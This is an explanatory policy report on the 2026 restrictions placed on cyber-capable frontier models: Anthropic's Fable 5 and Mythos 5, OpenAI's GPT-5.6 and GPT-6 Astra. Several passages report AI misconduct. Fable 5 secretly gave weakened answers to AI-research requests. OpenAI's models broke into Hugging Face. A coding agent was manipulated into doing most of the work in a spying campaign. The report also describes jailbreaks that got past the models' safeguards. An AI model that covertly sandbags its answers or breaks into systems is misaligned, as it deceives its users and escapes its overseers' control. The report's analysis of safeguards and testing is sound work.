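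The evidence for this side comes from defenders who have used the model. US banks found weaknesses they had missed, and Mozilla and other companies fixed far more flaws than usual. But most of these organisations had plenty of engineers, and their results may not apply to a hospital that already has more patches than it can install. Elderson's advice to banks without access suggests that much of the necessary work does not require the newest model.

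The case for narrow access is that every new user is another possible leak. Bailey considered some restriction an important part of managing the risk, and the Bank of England noted that attackers could compromise a trusted user's account or get around a model's safeguards. Outsiders did get into Mythos Preview, though they reportedly didn't use it for cybersecurity, and people have reportedly bypassed the safeguards on public models in some cases. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state got Anthropic's coding agent to help it by presenting the work as defensive security tests. The agent then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, a few of which the group broke into.

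The spying campaign shows how easily an attacker can pose as a defender, which is a good reason to check users' identities. It is weaker evidence for denying supervised banks access, because the attackers used a commercially available product, not a restricted model. In July, Bailey wrote that the new models seemed to have been used mainly for defense so far. On this evidence, it is hard to justify giving the model to large US banks but not to eurozone banks that can meet the same security requirements. The case for giving it to everyone who claims to be a defender is much weaker.

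A government could also protect small organisations by using a model on their behalf. The Bank of England has welcomed a plan by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, for a national cyber defence system that would use advanced AI. Such a system might protect small banks and hospitals without each of them needing access to the model. Britain would still need an American company to supply the model and the US government to allow it, unless the system used an open-weight model.

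## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: withdrawn after a US government order

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a similarly capable model to the general public, relying on misuse classifiers to block access to its most dangerous abilities. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic had made the earlier decisions to withhold models themselves, sometimes after talking to officials, but this time a government forced a company to withdraw a model already on sale.

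### One model under two names

Anthropic called the public version Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with the safeguards against cyber misuse lifted, and it went only to the Project Glasswing partners, who had been using Mythos Preview. Both versions cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of approved life scientists access to the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards in place.

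A classifier can't distinguish a maintainer's request for an exploit from a criminal's, so Anthropic blocked such requests for everyone on Fable 5 and gave vetted defenders access to Mythos 5. At launch, it told users about classifiers in three areas.

| Area | Requests the classifiers blocked | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, and other parts of an attack, such as moving from machine to machine | The model could make attacks much easier and cheaper |
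| Biology and chemistry | Most requests on these subjects | Blocking a narrow set of questions about weapons might no longer be enough |
| Distillation | Requests that looked like attempts to train a competing model on Fable 5's answers | Someone could release the copy without safeguards |

A blocked request went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and the user saw a notice. Developers who had built Fable 5 into their own products instead received a refusal that named the classifier responsible, and could have another Claude model retry the request. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, they paid nothing for a request that a classifier refused before the model produced any output.

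To leave a safety margin, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A user who narrowly got past them would then usually get help only with something harmless. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. Someone writing a sales report might never notice them, while a biologist would get the older model's answer to most questions about work. One ability biologists were missing was predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic had shown that its newest models did this better than specialised software, but it restricted the ability because it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

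Business customers also had to accept new rules on their data. Anthropic required all requests and answers on both versions to be kept for 30 days, including those sent through other cloud companies, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time staff looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. A law firm that had promised clients that no outside company would store their documents could no longer use Anthropic's best model for them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned business customers that safety monitoring now came close to potential government visibility.

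Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said it probably could not make any model immune to jailbreaks. It aimed to make jailbreaks so slow and costly to develop that it could detect an attacker before the method was widely used.

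### Silent limits on AI research

Anthropic also restricted a fourth kind of request, for help with building the most advanced AI models. At first, Fable 5 could give deliberately weakened answers to these requests without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a backlash within hours that included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy made it much easier to argue that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who had written about the GPT-2 decision in 2019, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging other people's.

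By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to send these requests, like the others, to Opus 4.8 with a notice. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard could also be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Anthropic had chosen the hidden one to release the model quickly, and now called this "the wrong tradeoff".

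The critics were right about the secrecy. A researcher who doesn't know that an answer was weakened may spend days on a bad design, or publish test results that understate what the model can do, whereas an open refusal would let them turn to another model. The apology left the restriction in place, though, so Howard's objection still applies. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

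### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its main demand was that Anthropic, until further notice, get a licence before providing the models to any destination in the world or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

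Under the export rules, a foreign person is any organisation incorporated outside the United States, or any individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The ban therefore covered many people living in the country, including some of Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because the order banning foreigners from using them took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address can show that a customer lives in Chicago but not whether she is American, and a single business account may serve hundreds of employees of different nationalities. Anthropic shut off both models that night and left its other models running. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and objected to treating one narrow jailbreak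 as grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Officials explained little over the following days. On 13 June an unnamed US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the department on 15 June. The public could not examine the legal grounds until 16 June, when Bloomberg published the letter.

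Two days later, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June. In the letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for the technical evidence. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what the company would have to do to get the order lifted.

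### The reasons officials gave

David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the fullest early defence of the order, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, explained the order publicly in testimony to a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reported his answers. Anthropic published its own fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

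| Question | Anthropic | Sacks or Kessler |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted the order? | A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards | Sacks: a demonstration by a partner that both sides trusted. Kessler: the government's own evaluation of the risks |
| How serious was the problem? | Fable 5 found flaws that weaker models could also find | Sacks: the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable |
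| Did officials first ask for a fix? | The government gave it only spoken evidence | Sacks: Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model |

Anthropic has confirmed Amazon's part, which previously rested on unnamed sources. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, saying only that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* instead traces the order to a technique that someone had posted on X two days earlier. That account was published before Anthropic named Amazon and is probably mistaken.

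Anthropic's description of the jailbreak changed slightly. On 12 June it said only that Fable 5 had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. This makes the officials' alarm easier to understand, but when Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, all of them produced the same demonstration. They included the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which the US government had no power to withdraw.

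If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. But Anthropic ran them itself and had an interest in the result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could provide independent evidence. When lawmakers asked Kessler who had analysed the risk, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It is hard to see how CAISI's work could support both the order and Anthropic's view of the safeguards, unless officials were worried about any jailbreak of a model with these abilities.

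### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls normally cover goods, software and technical information leaving the United States. They can also cover technology handed to a foreign national inside the country, which the rules call a deemed export. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which allows Commerce, without consulting the public, to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

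Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule on exports at risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

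Both grounds require an export, but a Fable 5 user only sends requests over the internet and receives answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members did not think Commerce already had this power.

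Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might reply. Commerce could argue that access to a model is access to the technology, because a foreign laboratory can distil the model. But under the existing rules, an American who gives a foreign colleague in the US a finished program in machine-readable form has not made a deemed export, even though the colleague might laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model count as access to the technology. Commerce could also treat individual answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyber weapon. That argument might cover some of Fable 5's answers, but the order covered the whole model.

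Even if using a model is an export, the order was much wider than the rule on military intelligence, since it applied to ordinary Canadians as well as Russian spies. Rozenshtein, who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, considered the legal authority plausible, though he doubted that remote use was an export. The later analyses, which could draw on the letter's text, make a worldwide ban difficult to defend on these grounds.

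The four House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the law's consultation process for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler testified that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to annul the order, arguing partly that it exceeded Commerce's powers. Commerce lifted the order a week later.

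### From partial approval to restoration

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The partners' foreign employees could use it too, as could Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass said the department had worked to protect both American leadership in AI and national security (Fortune, 2026). Lutnick wrote in the letter that Anthropic had addressed the risks behind the shutdown, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

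Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. This made sense if the officials mainly cared about who could use the model's cyber abilities, because the government knew which organisations would get Mythos 5, while any customer could try to get past Fable 5's classifiers.

During the same two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier to stop the jailbreak in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so Fable 5 was slightly less useful when customers regained access.

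Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, as Lutnick publicly confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned the next day, after 18 full days offline. S&P Global called the reversal partial, whereas Anthropic said that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models. The two accounts may differ because Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations by 30 June and was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

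The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the decision followed a set of security commitments by Anthropic. The company had tested models with the government for nearly two years, and now promised to do more:

- give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release;
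- tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- set up teams to work on the government's research priorities, and provide computing power for its tests;
- help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also opened a programme for outside security researchers to submit jailbreak reports, and started building a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

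### For and against the order

Defenders of the order can point out that governments recall other dangerous products before settling every technical question. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues, from an export lawyer's point of view, that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious choice is to stop access first and judge the merits later. Anthropic could restore access to Fable 5, but nobody could take back an exploit an attacker had already obtained. Sacks presented the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

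Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, and the company repeated on 12 June that it supported such a power. It objected that the government had used the power without a transparent process or published facts.

The critics have the better case on this point. When an order gives no reason, the company has to guess what to fix, and other developers can't tell whether their models might be next. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Secrecy also makes it harder to rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models,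 and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of hostility, but if the government had published a technical finding, outsiders could have checked it.

The order also kept Glasswing partners from using Mythos 5 for cyber defense for at least two weeks. Axios reported that the withdrawal had weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities. The damage is hard to measure because Mythos 5 had been available to partners for only three days, and those still using Mythos Preview may have kept it, since Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. Ordinary companies that checked their own code with Fable 5 lost less, because its classifiers already blocked most security work.

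Suspending Mythos 5 is the hardest part of the order to justify. Amazon had found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5, but Mythos 5's users already had Anthropic's permission to use its cyber abilities, so they did not need a jailbreak. Commerce may also have wanted to keep those abilities from foreign partners, but two weeks later it restored access for the foreign employees of trusted partners. An order limited to Fable 5 would have addressed the reported danger without cutting off the vetted defenders who used Mythos 5.

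A short suspension of Fable 5 is easier to defend, at least given what officials may have known on 12 June. They had a report from a credible company, one working demonstration, and the developer's admission that someone would probably find worse jailbreaks eventually. They could have checked within days whether older models did the same thing. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the case for the suspension was weak from then on, but Fable 5 stayed offline until July.

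The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. But a developer has an interest in giving low scores to jailbreaks of its own product, so a government that used the scale would still need to run its own tests and publish enough of the results for others to check.

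## GPT-5.6: customers approved by the US government

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before other outside organisations use them. Officials had until 1 August to work out the details. In late June, before they had finished, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had approved. OpenAI agreed. It released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

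### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May but cancelled the event. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China, according to PBS. The earlier version gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed version allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

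The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them in a way that an outsider could use. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A model that could help someone design a biological weapon but was no better at hacking than its predecessors would fall outside the order.

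The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop the test and a voluntary framework for developers. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, whose testing body, CAISI, evaluates AI models. Commerce had announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI released a policy paper proposing that CAISI do the evaluating instead of the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

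Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will use it early. The Associated Press (2026) placed the 30 days before a model's public release, but a Reuters report carried by TechCentral placed them before its release to trusted partners.

Reuters was right. The order provides for government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". It doesn't limit how long those partners can have exclusive access or set a date for public release. If the government used its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for another month, the public would wait about two months.

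The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of model releases, as the White House emphasised in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). This gives developers only limited protection, because officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models off the market.

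Other parts of the order dealt with problems that Project Glasswing exposed. The Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and help distribute patches. CISA had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order provided no new money for this and only told the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could help pay for finding vulnerabilities.

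### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before Anthropic switched off Fable 5. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, then asked OpenAI to limit the release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

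Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that he called after OpenAI had already shared its plans with other senior officials, so OpenAI's talks with the two White House offices had evidently not been enough.

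Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. OpenAI launched the preview on 26 June for about 20 organisations and expected to add more the following week. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI did not disclose the organisations' names or types. Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies.

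OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026) that, in the approval process, it shared names and the government gave feedback. It therefore seems that OpenAI proposed the customers and officials could object. The restriction covered the whole GPT-5.6 family, which includes the flagship model Sol, the mid-priced Terra and the cheapest model, Luna.

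### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's results suggested that Sol was close to Mythos Preview at some parts of an attack. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test based on 41 browser flaws, while writing about a third as much text. In separate tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

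These results are compatible because the top score on ExploitBench is roughly equivalent to taking over one browser tab. The model would also have to break out of the tab into the rest of the computer to complete an attack.

OpenAI rated all three models High for cybersecurity, one level below its highest threshold, Critical. Its policy allows the release of a High model with sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient. It had trained the models to refuse prohibited requests, and misuse classifiers checked answers as the models wrote them. In higher-risk cases, the system could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation.

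OpenAI tested these safeguards by using its own models to search for universal jailbreaks. The search took over 700,000 hours of processor time, or about a thousand processors running for a month. Outside experts also tried to get past the safeguards and were due to keep trying during the preview.

In its announcement, OpenAI attributed the phased release partly to the models' new abilities and to uncertainty about how people might combine them with other tools. But Altman wrote on X, in a post quoted by SmarterX, that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". OpenAI already had its test results when it planned that open launch, so the government's request seems to have been decisive.

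OpenAI was formally free to refuse because the order made cooperation voluntary. It said it agreed because doing so was the best route to a wider release within weeks. Anthropic's experience probably influenced the decision, although OpenAI did not say so. Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks by then, and a company that refused an informal request risked a formal order.

### Objections to the approved list

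Altman did not object to a required preview period for safety testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote. OpenAI argued that this kind of government control should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders, businesses and foreign partners.

An approved list gives some companies a new tool before their competitors, whereas a testing period with no outside users delays all customers equally. Anthropic had created the same problem when it chose its Glasswing partners. A government list also lets officials reward political allies or exclude companies they dislike. Roytburg and Nolan report critics' concern that rejected companies would have no published criteria to check and no way to appeal.

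Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had criticised Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5, said the United States had operated an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules or clear limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had already described the government's use of existing legal powers as "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". The comparison to licensing fairly describes the pressure on companies, although the law never required OpenAI to get a licence.

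In the administration's defence, officials had to deal with a model whose capabilities worried them when their deadline for creating a process was still five weeks away. Letting 20 organisations use it was less restrictive than keeping everyone out during the tests. But approving individual customers could protect the public only during the preview, because anyone could use GPT-5.6 from 9 July. To justify both the restriction and its removal, the government would need to show that the extra tests had reassured officials or that OpenAI had improved the safeguards.

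### What the review changed

CAISI ran more tests before the public release, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This process differed in several ways from the one in Trump's order.

| Step | Under the order | For GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | OpenAI previewed the models' capabilities for officials before 26 June |
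| Testing | The NSA director applies a classified cyber test | CAISI did further testing before the public release |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them, with no time limit | About 20 organisations at first, in a preview lasting 13 days |
| Public release | The order authorises no compulsory licence or approval | OpenAI released the models on 9 July |

Altman told CNBC on the day of the release that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did not say what the changes were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Altman thought government testing was good if it was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected it to go more smoothly next time.

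The review did not change OpenAI's published risk ratings. OpenAI's system cards for the June preview and the July release both rate the three models High, but not Critical, for cybersecurity. Both also report that Sol and Terra could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. Any important changes were therefore more likely in the safeguards than in the assessment of what the models could do.

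Administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Without a report from CAISI or details from Altman, outsiders can't tell whether the testers found a serious weakness or OpenAI made only minor adjustments.

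OpenAI said the government had given it permission for the release, but a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. The official may be right about the law, but the statement is hard to reconcile with a preview in which the government approved individual customers. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House, complained in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) of "far too much confusion" about the vetting process.

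### The framework since August

The White House announced on 3 August that officials had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft but had not seen the details of the final version before a briefing the next day, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor's sources expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

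The government has kept the framework private. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would get the details. Outsiders could not tell how officials would choose trusted partners or whether foreign governments would qualify. The order classifies the cyber test but not the framework, and an official argued that the White House didn't have to share the framework with everyone just because it was unclassified.

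It is reasonable to keep the cyber test secret because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason does not apply to rules on how officials choose partners, protect a company's secrets or handle disagreements. A developer left out of the briefing needs those rules to decide whether to take part. In September the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House to publish the framework.

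In early September, Altman said OpenAI had submitted a later model, GPT-6 Astra, for government review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place, so a complete list of reviewed models may never appear.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna probably went through some form of US testing later that month, since the White House reportedly wanted this done before Britain's institute received them. Testing thus seems to have become routine, but the reports of the White House's request don't show whether these tests took place under the framework or whether any of the models met the secret threshold.

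In mid-October, the unanswered questions listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still included questions about which models were covered and about sharing models with foreign governments. *United States* (Tam) reports that federal policy was still voluntary in late November. Members of Congress from both parties had proposed bills requiring evaluations before release, but none had become law.

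## GPT-6 Astra: released above OpenAI's highest cyber threshold

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework lets OpenAI release a Critical model if it judges the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI decided it could sell the model while holding back its most dangerous abilities. The public version refuses most advanced cyber work, while a small group of testers got a version that does more of it. Anthropic had made a similar split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

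### What High and Critical require

OpenAI rates a model High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It rates a model Critical if, without human help, the model can write zero-day exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. A hardened system is one whose owners have closed the usual routes of attack.

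Models rated High make existing dangers worse, while models rated Critical could create a threat with no ready precedent, such as a lone attacker breaking into military or industrial systems. The border is less clear in practice, because OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* (December 2025) counts a model as High if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. The two levels then differ only in the number of systems and the amount of human help.

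Before releasing a High model, OpenAI needs strong safeguards against misuse. It must also protect the weights from theft, and it needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using the model widely inside the company. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not written that standard when it published the framework in April 2025.

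### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as if every new model could reach High. In February 2026 it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

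On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the weights. It also started monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

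OpenAI had already slowed down for another reason. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the runs resume one by one. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks) on the models it planned to release. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed this pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

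The same announcement said that staff have 30 minutes to show that an alarm of the monitoring system's most serious kind is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it. Jakob Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, told reporters there was "an incredible feeling of urgency", partly because other developers would soon have similar models (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

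OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. A limited set of organisations got access first, and OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), promised access to paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the coming days.

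### The tests behind the rating

OpenAI's best evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. Its security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let up to 64 copies of the model work together. The experts could supervise the work for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used browser, including a way past the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual defences. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine within 12 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) withholds the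 names of both products because some systems may still be unpatched.

Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, where Claude Mythos Preview had gained full control through 21 of the 41 browser flaws. Some of that score probably came from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous best model, and used two zero-days it found during the test.

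The other tests also showed a large improvement over Sol. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, ran the first two.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks, counting any success | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software of the kind OpenAI uses to contain models | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
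| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |

Astra still failed at many tasks. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, the broad set of known flaws used earlier to test Mythos Preview, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges.

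Irregular's finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's tests on hardened software. The two may have defined "hardened" differently, or OpenAI may have given the model more time and run more copies of it. One browser and one operating system are weak evidence for "many" critical systems. Irregular's results add some support, because Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. OpenAI appears to have read its threshold cautiously, which makes the rating more credible as a warning but also means that Astra may only just meet the definition.

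### What the public can use and what OpenAI holds back

The public version can do defensive work such as reviewing code for security problems, but OpenAI blocks it from creating exploits. OpenAI measured the effect by giving the same tasks to Astra with its standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, a less restricted setting for approved defenders. The standard version completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, and Daybreak Blue completed 92%. For simulated attacks like those security teams run against their own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Daybreak Blue also completed every task involving finding, analysing and patching flaws.

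Even approved defenders don't get full access to Astra's cyber capabilities. Under the Daybreak Blue setting, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests that went beyond the setting's intended uses.

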